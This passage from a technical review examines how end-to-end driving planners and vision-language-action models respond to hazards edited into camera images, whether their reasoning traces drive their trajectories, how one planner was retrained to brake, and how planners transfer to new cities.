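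In another test, Wagner and colleagues made the Alpamayo models choose words increasingly at random until their traces were gibberish. Coherence fell sharply, but the driving score fell only moderately. The trajectory generator also has access to the model's internal representation of the images, so it can plan with little use of the text. OneVL is an even clearer case. It produces its trajectory from internal steps that come before the written explanation, so the explanation has no influence on the plan, yet OneVL is the most coherent of the four driving models. A trace can therefore match the plan without having caused it. ReactBench-AD examines the link by swapping reasoning traces, and others have investigated why Alpamayo 1.5 can describe an obstacle without braking for it.

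These results come from open-loop tests, which may underestimate the value of the reasoning. Seo and Joa also removed Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and renders new camera images as the car moves. Removing the trace reduced the plans' open-loop error relative to the recorded drives by 3.3%, but made closed-loop driving worse. The planner completed 243 of 300 scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision, down from 252 with the trace, and it caused 21 collisions, up from 13. Each scene was run only once, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The scenes were also not selected for rare events, so the effect could be larger or smaller in the long tail.

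## Hazards added to real camera images: ExceptionDrive and ReactBench-AD

WOD-E2E and KITScenes LongTail have no recordings of the same moment with and without a rare event. If a planner slows down near a crash site, it may be responding to the crash or continuing a slowdown that the human driver had already begun. Two tests from autumn 2026 can distinguish these cases by editing a hazard into a real scene and giving the planner both versions, a counterfactual pair that differs only in the hazard. ExceptionDrive covers many kinds of hazard but places them imprecisely, while ReactBench-AD places three kinds of object exactly on the car's path. In both tests the planners drove into most of the hazards, and a planner without a language model scored best on ExceptionDrive.

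### How ExceptionDrive adds its hazards

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines 21 tasks in six families. Sudden emergence, such as a hidden pedestrian stepping into the road, makes up 26% of the final pairs. Conflicts over a gap when passing something account for 25%, blocked lanes for 20%, road-surface hazards such as a collapsed road for 17%, intersection conflicts for 9%, and conflicts over signals and rules for 4%. Each task specifies which scenes suit it, what to insert and where, and which responses are acceptable. The same stopped vehicle may require the car to stop, yield or drive around it, depending on the vehicle's position and how much room there is.

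Combining the 850 source scenes from nuScenes with the 21 tasks gave 17,850 possible edits. A VLM used each scene's camera views to select 3,446 suitable combinations. For each one, it chose where to place the hazard relative to the car and wrote editing instructions for every camera view in which the hazard would appear. An image-editing model then made the edits, instructed to leave the road, lighting and other traffic unchanged. Another VLM check rejected 265 edits for problems such as an implausible hazard or an unclear conflict, which left 3,181 pairs. Luo and colleagues inspected 168 of these by hand and accepted 163.

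The editor relies on written instructions rather than a geometric model to keep a hazard consistent between cameras. A planner that combines several cameras may therefore receive two slightly different positions for the same hole in the road.

### Scoring a plan without a correct answer

Once a hazard is added to an image, the recorded human trajectory can no longer serve as the correct answer. If the edit shows a collapsed road, for example, the human driver's path runs straight through the hole, so a low L2 error would reward driving into it. Luo and colleagues instead mark a four-sided hazard region on the ground for each pair. This region is the area a physical hazard occupies or, for a signal or right-of-way task, an area the car must not enter.

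They then trace the area that the car's outline would sweep along the planned trajectory. The Unsafe Rate (UR) is the share of plans in which this area touches the hazard region:

UR = (1/N) Σ uᵢ

Here N is the number of pairs, and uᵢ is 1 if plan i touches the region and 0 if it doesn't. Hazard Clearance Compliance (HCC) also takes account of how much room the plan leaves:

HCC = (1/N) Σ (1 − uᵢ) × min(dᵢ / d_safe, 1)

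The distance dᵢ is the smallest gap between the swept area and the region, and d_safe is the required gap. Suppose d_safe is 1 m and a planner faces three hazards. It hits the first, passes 0.4 m from the second and stops 3 m short of the third. Its UR is 33%, and its HCC is (0 + 0.4 + 1)/3, or 47%.

Another measure, the Counterfactual Trajectory Shift, is the average distance between the plans for the original and edited scenes. It measures how much the plan changes, but the change can be in the wrong direction.

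| Planner | Language model | UR | HCC | Trajectory shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | No | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | Yes | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | Yes | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | No | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | Yes | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | No | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m |

Every planner entered the hazard region in more than three quarters of the pairs. Impromptu VLA changed its plans the most, by 2.20 m on average, but still drove into 79% of the hazards.

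*ST-P3*, a 2022 paper by Hu, Chen and colleagues, describes a planner that predicts which parts of the road vehicles and pedestrians will occupy, generates a varied set of trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. ST-P3 leads Impromptu VLA by only 0.8 points on UR and 1.4 on HCC. With 3,181 pairs, each UR has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The table still contains no sign that a language model helps, since planners with and without one appear near both the top and the bottom.

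The planners differ more in how much room they leave when they avoid a hazard. On average, plans that avoid the hazard region leave 96% of the required gap for ST-P3, 93% for Impromptu VLA and 57% for AutoVLA. These figures are HCC divided by the share of plans that avoid the region.

ST-P3's results by hazard family are hard to reconcile with the idea that its wide margins come from its penalty for driving into occupied space. Its HCC is 20.0% for sudden emergence and 21.2% for road-surface hazards, although it predicts the positions of vehicles and pedestrians but not of holes. AutoVLA's scores also vary little, from 9.6% to 12.9% across all six families. If most of the safe plans came from recognizing the hazard, the scores for pedestrians and holes would probably differ more.

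Some of the plans may have missed the region by chance. Luo and colleagues don't report how often the planners' original plans, made without the hazard in view, would have touched the same regions. A planner that often drifts from the human driver's path would avoid some hazards without responding to them, and neither UR nor HCC measures whether the car stays on the road.

In a simpler task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B only had to choose one of five strategies, such as stopping or preparing to pass. It picked an acceptable one in 51.9% of cases. When another VLM first wrote a short record of the hazard and a recommended strategy, acceptable choices rose to 70.7%, and choices that were not cautious enough fell from 45.5% to 29.2%. As on interPlan and KITScenes, the language model was more useful for choosing an action than the trajectories in the table would suggest, though Qwen2.5-VL-7B was not one of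 the seven planners.

### When the hazard region is in the wrong place

A hazard added to a camera image has no measured position because the lidar recorded an empty road, so Luo and colleagues had to estimate the hazard region from the edited images. They used the camera-only model from *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which converts several views into a map seen from above, and checked its output against the intended location and the camera calibration. Li, Wang and colleagues describe the conversion from flat images as "ill-posed", because one image fits many possible depths. They trained the model to detect ten nuScenes object categories, none of which covers a collapsed road surface.

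*BEVDet* (2021) compared seven camera-only detectors on nuScenes and found average position errors between 0.53 and 0.74 m for correctly detected objects. Those were real objects from familiar categories, so the error for a painted hole may well be larger.

An error of this size rarely changes UR for a hazard in the middle of the lane. For example, a car 1.8 m wide and a hazard 1 m wide overlap until their centres are 1.4 m apart, so a car driving straight at the hazard would still overlap its region after a sideways shift of 0.7 m. UR is more sensitive for hazards near the edge of the lane and for the gap conflicts that make up a quarter of the pairs. HCC is even more sensitive, because with a required gap of 1 m, an error of 0.7 m can change a plan's score by 0.7 out of 1.

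Misplacement can make a safe plan look unsafe, but it can also make a planner that ignores hazards look safe by moving the region off its path. Misplacement is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Unsafe Rates near 80%. The ranking of the planners is much less certain, because six of the seven have Unsafe Rates within 5.3 points of each other.

### An object exactly on the car's path

Theodoridis and colleagues built ReactBench-AD in the opposite order, first choosing the object's position in three dimensions and then working out how it would appear in each camera. They used the human driver's recorded path to find where the front bumper was 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later. There they placed a standing pedestrian, the rear of a stationary car, or a pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s and arrives at the same moment as the car. A car that continues as recorded therefore hits the object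 after that time.

ReactBench-AD rendered its objects from 42 models of people and seven of vehicles. Lidar measurements from the original scene determined the height of the ground and which parts of the object a nearer vehicle should hide. The object appears in the correct position in up to four cameras and in all four frames of recent history. A program then checked that no pixels outside the object and its shadow had changed. ExceptionDrive's image editor does not guarantee this, and neither do methods that remove pedestrians from recorded scenes by painting over them.

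The test contains 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles, a public set of NVIDIA recordings, with the car traveling at 5 to 40 km/h. To stop within the distance it would cover in the look-ahead time τ at a steady speed v, the car must decelerate at v/(2τ). At 20 km/h, that is 5.6 m/s² for a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds and 1.4 m/s², which is gentle braking, for 2.0 seconds. Some collisions at 0.5 seconds are unavoidable even when braking at 8 m/s², about the limit for a car on a dry road, but excluding those scenes changes the results by at most 0.2 points.

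A plan counts as safe if it causes no collision in its first 4 seconds and, in the NAVSIM scenes, also stays on the road. The NVIDIA recordings have no maps, so only collisions count there. The edit effect is

ΔP = P(plan made with the object in view) − P(plan made without it)

Both plans are scored with the object present, but only one was made with the object in view. The second term is therefore the result the planner would have had if it had ignored the hazard.

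Suppose a car is travelling at 18 km/h (5 m/s) with a standing pedestrian 10 m ahead, which is a look-ahead of 2 seconds. The original plan continues at 5 m/s and hits the pedestrian. If the new plan brakes at 1 m/s², it still hits the pedestrian, at 8 km/h. The edit effect on safety is zero, but a separate measure records the 10 km/h drop in contact speed. If the new plan brakes at 1.5 m/s², it stops after 8.3 m, and the scene counts as a success.

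Averaged over the NVIDIA scenes, the results for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian look like this:

| Look-ahead | Braking needed at 20 km/h | Safe without the pedestrian in view | Safe with the pedestrian in view | Edit effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5.6 m/s² | 0.0% | 0.2% | +0.2 |
| 1.0 s | 2.8 m/s² | 0.0% | 5.1% | +5.1 |
| 1.5 s | 1.9 m/s² | 0.2% | 21.8% | +21.6 |
| 2.0 s | 1.4 m/s² | 2.3% | 38.0% | +35.7 |

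The bottom row shows the best result any model achieved in the whole test, with 62% of the plans still unsafe.

### Four VLAs and two world-action models

Theodoridis and colleagues tested two world-action models as well as four VLAs. According to *VLANeXt Family* (2026), a world-action model replaces the vision-language model with a pretrained video-generation model and learns to predict future images and actions together. The hope is that pretraining on video, like pretraining on web data, gives the model useful knowledge. A model that can predict how a video of a street continues should have learned how pedestrians walk and cars brake.

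*DriveWAM* (2026) predicts a compressed version of the coming video frames, then plans a trajectory that fits them. *SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses video prediction only during training, to help the model learn useful features, and skips it while driving to save time. All of these planners do well on ordinary scenes. In the NAVSIM comparison in *SimWAM*, the human driver has a PDMS of 94.8, SimWAM 91.9, ReCogDrive 90.8, DriveWAM 90.1 and AutoVLA 89.1.

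The table gives the edit effects in percentage points at a look-ahead of 2.0 seconds, the easiest setting.

| Planner | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
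| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM (world-action) | NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| SimWAM (world-action) | NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

The four planners trained on NAVSIM barely react. When they fail to avoid a collision, they lower the contact speed by less than 2 km/h in every setting, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 lowers it by up to 10 km/h. With a crossing pedestrian in view, 35% of AutoVLA's plans shifted by less than 5 cm on average. The figure was 61% with the side cameras named in AutoVLA's paper, which differ from those in its released code.

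Alpamayo's better results may come from its training data, which NVIDIA puts at 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1.5 and about 115,000 for Alpamayo 2. However, Alpamayo 2 braked less than Alpamayo 1.5 despite having more training data. The models recognised the standing pedestrian about equally often in their traces (60% and 56%), but by the end of the 4 seconds Alpamayo 1.5 had slowed by 13.0 km/h relative to its original plan and Alpamayo 2 by 7.7 km/h.

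Alpamayo 2's results also show why a test needs the original plan, made without the hazard in view, and a check for leaving the road. NAVSIM's cameras are unfamiliar to Alpamayo 2. 43% of its original plans avoided the spot where the standing pedestrian would be added, but most of these hit something else or left the road, and only 11% of all the original plans were safe. With the pedestrian in view, 52% of its plans avoided the pedestrian, but only 24% were safe. ExceptionDrive's Unsafe Rate counts only contact with the hazard, so a planner that plans poorly with unfamiliar cameras could appear fairly cautious.

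The human driver had an empty road, so the car's past motion shows no braking. This may also make the hazards harder to react to, because a planner that relies on the car's recent motion, as the nuScenes planners did, would keep driving without braking. Theodoridis and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Could unrealistic images explain the failures?

The inserted objects aren't fully photorealistic, so a planner might fail to recognise them. Theodoridis and colleagues ran a standard object detector on the edited front-camera images, and it found the object in 99.3% of them. A planner could still treat a detectable object as an artefact, so they also built a test from unedited images.

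The test uses 308 NAVSIM scenes in which the car was moving slowly, with a real, nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m ahead. The images are unchanged, but the speed and past positions in the planner's input are altered so that the car appears to be heading for a collision. This works for ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM because they receive a single image, which can't contradict the false speed. None of the three produced a safe plan at look-aheads of 0.5 or 1.0 seconds. At most 1% of plans were safe at 1.5 seconds, where braking at 3 m/s² would always have been enough, and 23% to 29% were safe at 2.0 seconds. Because the images were unaltered, poor rendering is not the main problem for these planners.

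Image realism matters more for edits made by a generative model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes from Germany. Gemini also judged the responses. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the hazard in its reasoning trace in 16.9% of cases and in its trajectory in 15.4%, but the trace correctly explained the trajectory in only 4.6%, or about three scenes.

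Those numbers are far below Alpamayo's recognition of pedestrians in ReactBench-AD. The hazards are stranger, but none of the tested models had trained on AI-generated images either, so Foutter and colleagues treat their results as a rough indication. They also trained their own planner with an extra reward for reasoning that agrees with the scene and the trajectory. It reached 7.6% on the combined measure, which they describe as 1.6 times Alpamayo's result, a difference of about two scenes.

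### Swapping the reasoning traces

Only the two Alpamayo models could show whether written reasoning helps in ReactBench-AD. AutoVLA produced the same generic text for every scene.

When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian into the NVIDIA scenes, the Alpamayo traces usually mentioned the pedestrian and changed to an instruction to slow down or stop. In most cases the trajectory still didn't brake enough, and Alpamayo 1.5 shows the same mismatch between trace and trajectory in closed-loop driving. With the stationary car, the description itself was often wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%, and the usual instruction from Alpamayo 1.5 was to keep its distance, as if the car were moving.

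Theodoridis and colleagues swapped the traces within each pair to separate the effect of the images from that of the text. One trajectory came from the original images with the hazard trace, and another from the edited images with the empty-road trace. They compared these with the two normal combinations at a look-ahead of 2.0 seconds. Having the object in the images improved safety the most. A trace about yielding to an absent pedestrian had a smaller effect. When the object was in the images, the matching trace made the plans safer than the empty-road trace did.

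They then replaced the traces with fixed sentences. A sentence ordering an immediate full stop because of the pedestrian or car raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 6.9 to 15.3 points, depending on the object, but more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. None of the five sentences they tried changed Alpamayo 2's share by more than 2.6 points.

Alpamayo 2 also depended less on its trace in ordinary scenes. Hiding the trace text from the trajectory generator moved the plans by 0.89 m on average for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.55 m for Alpamayo 2. New random noise moved both models' plans by almost the same amount (0.68 and 0.69 m), so Alpamayo 2 isn't less sensitive to changes in general. The trace influences the plans of both models, but too weakly to turn a correct warning into an emergency stop.

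### Better scores, weaker reactions

Theodoridis and colleagues checked when the reactions were lost by comparing public versions of ReCogDrive and SimWAM from each stage of training. ReCogDrive's three stages are training the VLM on driving data, imitation learning, and reinforcement learning on PDMS. SimWAM has only the last two. The comparison uses the 2-billion-parameter ReCogDrive and is limited to the 1,762 NAVSIM scenes with speeds below 20 km/h, because none of the versions reacted much at higher speeds.

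| Planner and stage | PDMS | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, VLM only | 84.1 | +2.4 | +5.0 | +10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, after imitation | 86.5 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, after reinforcement learning | 90.8 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| SimWAM, after imitation | 90.3 | +0.5 | +2.1 | +6.1 |
| SimWAM, after reinforcement learning | 91.9 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +4.1 |

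PDMS rises at every stage while the safety gain falls for every object. PDMS penalises collisions, but ordinary scenes seldom require hard braking to avoid them, and unnecessary stops reduce progress. Training on these scenes can therefore raise the score while making a planner less likely to brake. Part of the largest drop may have another cause, because ReCogDrive also switches at that stage from writing its trajectory with the VLM to using a separate generator. The smaller drop after reinforcement learning does not coincide with such a switch.

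None of the ReCogDrive versions reacts well, and even the VLM alone gained only 10 points in the easiest case. The results therefore don't show that ReCogDrive once had good emergency braking and lost it.

### Teaching ReCogDrive to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues then tried to repair ReCogDrive, starting from the version that had finished imitation learning. During reinforcement learning, the planner generates a group of candidate trajectories for each scene, and training makes the better ones more likely. Adding edited scenes to this stage, the obvious method, fails if the planner never produces a good candidate. In a trial on 300 edited scenes with 32 candidates each, only 1.3% of the groups contained a safe trajectory that training would have encouraged, and none of the groups for stationary cars did.

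They therefore constructed the correct answers themselves. An artificial target keeps the human driver's path but changes the speed along it, so that the car stops 1 m before the object. With an initial speed v₀ and a distance Δs to the stopping point, the deceleration is

a = min(v₀² / (2Δs), 8 m/s²)

and the distance covered after t seconds is v₀t − ½at² until the car stops. At 20 km/h with a look-ahead of 1.0 second, the object is 5.6 m away and the stopping point 4.6 m away. The target brakes at 3.4 m/s² and stops after 1.6 seconds. If even 8 m/s² can't prevent the collision, the target still brakes as hard as possible.

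A planner trained only on these examples could learn to brake whenever an image contains an artificial-looking object. To prevent this, Theodoridis and colleagues added decoy scenes, in which the same objects are about 4 m to the side of the car's path and the correct answer is to drive on as the human driver did. The training set has 11,742 hazard scenes and as many decoy scenes, built from 1,957 NAVSIM training scenes. Each pass through the data also included 11,742 unedited scenes so that the planner would keep driving normally.

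They trained only the trajectory generator (the action head), for three passes or 276 updates, and left the VLM frozen. They didn't tune the training settings.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain on ReactBench-AD, all objects and look-aheads | +0.5 | +41.4 |
| Change in contact speed when both plans collide | −0.3 km/h | −9.9 km/h |
| PDMS on ordinary NAVSIM scenes | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Safety gain with animals in the path | +0.1 | +28.1 |
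| Safe plans with real stationary vehicles ahead | 6.8% | 54.2% |

The small loss in PDMS came mainly from slower progress, while the collision score improved slightly. On the original versions of the test scenes, the repaired planner shortened its plan by 20% or more in only 0.9% of cases, so the repair hadn't made it overly cautious in general.

The last two rows test whether the planner learned something more general than braking for rendered people and cars. The animals were a camel, a horse, a cow, a roe deer and a sheep, and the training scenes contained no animals. The planner reacted to them less than to the familiar objects but far more than before. The real vehicles are those in the 308 unedited images described earlier, so the planner can't have relied on traces of editing to detect them.

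Theodoridis and colleagues infer that the frozen VLM already represents whether the path ahead is blocked, and that ReCogDrive lacked only the appropriate response. They add that although rare situations are endless, the responses they require, such as emergency braking, are few enough to teach directly. The results fit this view well and place the weakness in turning the VLM's representations into driving actions, where the case for web pretraining was already doubtful.

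It is less clear that the useful knowledge came from the web, because the VLM had also trained on driving questions and trajectories, and the experiment has no comparison planner without a language model. The repaired planner still makes unsafe plans in more than half of the edited scenes and in 46% of the real ones.

### Whether the repair would last in closed-loop driving

ReactBench-AD and the repair are both open-loop. A car on the road makes a new plan several times a second, so a planner that reacts too weakly with 2.0 seconds left might brake harder with 1.5 seconds left and still stop in time. ReactBench-AD doesn't measure these delayed reactions. It could also overestimate the repaired planner, because a plan to brake only helps if the next plans also brake. The test is also narrow, with three main objects and one situation, an obstacle close ahead.

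A similar repair has had mixed results in closed loop. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) reconstructed 53 nuScenes scenes in 3D, sent vehicles onto a collision course with the car, and computed a path for the car to swerve or brake in time. They trained UniAD and SparseDrive on 100 of these scenarios and 100 ordinary scenes, then tested both planners in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that renders collision-course scenes with a different method.

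| | Open-loop collisions at 3 s, before | After | Closed-loop collisions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 9.6% | 3.6% | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive | 10.8% | 7.7% | 52.7% | 28.2% |

UniAD improved more in the open-loop test, but its closed-loop collision rate hardly changed, while SparseDrive's fell by almost half. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of candidate trajectories, and nine evasive ones had been added to its original 18. The additions alone made it slightly worse, with collisions in 57.0% of runs, so the improvement depended on the training. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that ready-made evasive trajectories may have made the new behaviour easier to learn, but they didn't test this separately.

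SparseDrive's improvement shows that a planner without a language model can learn to avoid collisions from artificial examples. Given UniAD's result, ReCogDrive's 41-point gain doesn't yet show how often ReCogDrive would avoid a collision when driving.

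## Moving a planner to a new city: the counterfactual check-up

A planner that moves to a new city meets unfamiliar streets, traffic rules and driving habits all at once. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested whether benchmark scores are a good guide to choosing a planner that will keep clear of pedestrians after such a move. They compared the ranking of six planners on two benchmarks with how often each planner kept clear of pedestrians in Singapore. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.43 for nuScenes L2 error and 0.09 for the NAVSIM score. To find out why the rankings differed, they edited the pedestrians out of the images and found that most plans hardly changed.

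### Training in one nuScenes city and testing in the other

Earlier transfer tests relied on L2 error. nuScenes covers two cities, so researchers can train a planner in one and test it in the other, as Pan, Yaman and colleagues (2024) did in *VLP*. VLP adds a language model to UniAD and VAD, but only during training. The language model converts written descriptions of the correct answers, such as an object's class, position and future path, into vectors, and the planner learns to represent the same objects similarly.

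| L2 error | Standard split | Tested in Boston after training in Singapore | Tested in Singapore after training in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.03 m | 1.24 m | 1.05 m |
| UniAD with VLP | 0.74 m | 1.14 m | 0.87 m |
| VAD | 0.78 m | 0.86 m | 0.78 m |
| VAD with VLP | 0.55 m | 0.73 m | 0.63 m |

VLP has the lower error in both cities, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it generalizes remarkably well. However, it reduces error by 17% to 19% in Singapore and 8% to 15% in Boston, compared with 28% to 29% on the standard split. The standard split shares most of its streets between training and validation, so part of VLP's larger gain there may come from helping the planners memorize those streets. This explanation is uncertain because the test scenes also differ across the three comparisons.

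*Generative Planning with 3D-vision Language Pre-training for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a similar pattern for GPVL, a planner whose language model also generates the trajectory. GPVL's error is 40% lower than VAD's on the standard split (0.43 m against 0.72 m), but only 25% lower in one direction of the city-to-city transfer (0.57 m against 0.76 m).

A planner can recover some of the loss by adapting as it drives. The SparseDrive model trained only on Boston had a collision rate of 0.01% there and 0.10% to 0.51% in three Singapore districts. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports that adjusting the model during the test recovered 10% to 36% of the lost L2 accuracy, depending on the district.

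The change in driving side may not be the main difficulty in moving a planner between the two cities, though it is the most obvious difference. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a planner trained in simulation without human examples. A version trained only on US maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for one whose training maps included Singapore. The US-only version had apparently learned to follow the lanes instead of always keeping right. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), practice in a simulation of the new city helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right in both, as between cities with opposite driving sides. Junction layouts and traffic patterns differ in either case.

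### Giving the planner a local driving manual

A language model can read traffic rules that the driving data never demonstrated. Li, Wang and colleagues used this ability in LLaDA, a tool described in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*. LLaDA takes as input a plan such as "turn right", a description of the scene and the local driver's handbook. GPT-4 picks a few keywords, a program finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 revises the plan. When a driver from San Francisco wants to turn right on red in New York, LLaDA advises against it unless a sign permits the turn.

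Li and colleagues also connected LLaDA to a GPT-Driver model fine-tuned only on Singapore data. In Boston, LLaDA's written guidance reduced the L2 error from 0.63 to 0.62 m and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. These gains are tiny, though they present them as successful adaptation. This is also a poor test of adapting to traffic rules, because every plan starts from the human driver's position in the correct lane, so GPT-Driver rarely has to decide which side to drive on.

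The rules also need checking. In one example, LLaDA's instruction is to move right when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a German motorway. German drivers in the leftmost lane have to move left, to open a corridor between the lanes. In a survey of 24 people, 70% of the answers were that LLaDA's instructions strictly followed the law. LLaDA also depends on accurate scene descriptions, and Li and colleagues consider it too slow to use while driving.

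### Removing the pedestrian

Yang and colleagues tested whether planners react to a person in front of the car, which neither L2 error nor a correct traffic rule shows. They gave each planner three versions of a frame: the original, one without the pedestrian, and one darkened to resemble night.

To remove the pedestrian, one model outlines the person and another fills the gap with plausible background. To darken the image, a formula reduces brightness and colour and adds a blue tint and noise. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in all of the originals, in 8.5% of the images with the pedestrian removed and in 89.9% of the darkened ones. The originals are unedited, so unrealistic rendering can't explain a planner's failure to react to the pedestrian in them, as it might if the hazard had been inserted.

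The average distance between two plans X and Y over 2.5 seconds is

D(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ ‖Xₜ − Yₜ‖

where n is the number of time points. F is this distance between the original plan and the plan without the pedestrian, and I is the distance between the original plan and the plan for the darkened image. F measures how much the pedestrian matters to the plan. I measures how much the plan moves after a change that shouldn't matter.

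Suppose a car is travelling at 4 m/s and a pedestrian is standing 10 m ahead. The table shows how far along the road each plan puts the car.

| Time | Pedestrian removed | Original image | Darkened image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 4.0 m | 3.8 m | 4.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 6.0 m | 5.2 m | 5.6 m |
| 2.0 s | 8.0 m | 6.2 m | 6.8 m |
| 2.5 s | 10.0 m | 6.8 m | 7.6 m |

Over these five points, F is (0 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.8 + 3.2)/5 = 1.2 m, and I is 0.4 m. Clearance is the distance to the pedestrian minus 1.4 m, to allow for the size of the car and the person. It averages 3.8 m with the pedestrian in view and 2.6 m without, a gain of 1.2 m. Yang and colleagues count a response as real avoidance if F and the gain in clearance are both at least 0.5 m and F is larger than I, so this example qualifies.

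Yang and colleagues applied the test to 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. The six planners were LTF and DiffusionDrive, which use a front camera, DiffusionDriveV2, which also uses lidar, and three VLAs: SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5. The car was standing still in most scenes, so staying put was usually correct. They therefore reran every scene with the speed input set to 4 and 8 m/s. In 787 of the 4,428 combinations of planner, scene and speed, the plan made without the pedestrian in view came within 1 m of the person. Only 15 of these (1.9%) were real avoidance, even though they dropped the comparison with I at the substituted speeds.

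The definition of avoidance is too strict for some correct stops, however, because average clearance also increases when the car drives past the pedestrian. Suppose the car is travelling at 8 m/s and the pedestrian is standing 8 m ahead. A plan that drives through the person is 12 m beyond them after 2.5 seconds, and its average clearance is about 3.8 m. A plan that brakes hard and stops 2 m short averages 1.8 m, so the correct response counts as a 2 m loss of clearance.

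The 1.9% may therefore miss some real stops, but it can't miss many. For every planner, seeing the pedestrian changed the median planned distance by at most 8 cm in these 787 cases. If the planners had usually braked, the change would have been much larger.

Plans that did change in response to the pedestrian often moved in the wrong direction. At the recorded speeds, removing the pedestrian noticeably shifted 121 plans. The pedestrian's presence had increased the clearance in 43 of these cases and reduced it in 42. SimLingo accounts for most of the reductions, while DiffusionDrive seldom reacted but usually increased the clearance when it did.

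In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) found similarly erratic responses in Alpamayo 1. They removed 3,062 objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes scenes. Large vehicles and red traffic lights tended to change the plans most, as they should, but in one scene a tennis racket had the largest effect. In 49% of cases, removing an object brought the planner's best trajectory closer to the human's. When they repeated the test with different random seeds, only 40% of the objects that had ranked among a scene's three most influential did so again. These results overstate the problem somewhat, because Alpamayo normally receives a series of frames from several cameras, and here it received one still image.

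### Five exams

Yang and colleagues also used 236 nuScenes frames, 88 from Boston and 148 from Singapore, to examine five aspects of each planner:

- *Exposure* is the length of the planned path divided by that of the human driver's path.
- *Hazard sensitivity* measures how much safer the plan becomes when the planner can see a pedestrian who requires a reaction.
- *Scaling* is the rank correlation between that benefit and the braking the situation demands.
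- *Specificity* measures whether the plan stays the same when a pedestrian who requires no reaction disappears. It is exp(−D/0.5 m), so a shift of 10 cm gives 0.82.
- *Lighting* is the average F divided by the average I, and should be well above 1.

Hazard sensitivity combines four differences between the plans with and without the pedestrian in view:

HS = ¼ (ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh ΔS)

A is 1 if the plan avoids contact and 0 if it doesn't. C is the closest approach in metres, limited to between 0 and 1. T is the share of the 2.5 seconds that passes before the car comes within 1 m, and S is the average clearance. The braking plan in the table above would score (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.83)/4 = 0.76. The problem with average clearance affects this measure less because three of its four terms reward stopping properly.

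| Planner | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting | Hits at 8 m/s, pedestrian in view | Hits at 8 m/s, pedestrian removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| SimLingo (VLA) | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
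| AutoVLA (VLA) | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (VLA) | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

Hazard sensitivity is 0.57 when the human driver's path replaces the planner's plan in the calculation. The three VLAs have the three lowest values, so their language models bring no visible benefit here. Unfamiliar data does not explain their low values, since AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 were both trained on nuScenes data.

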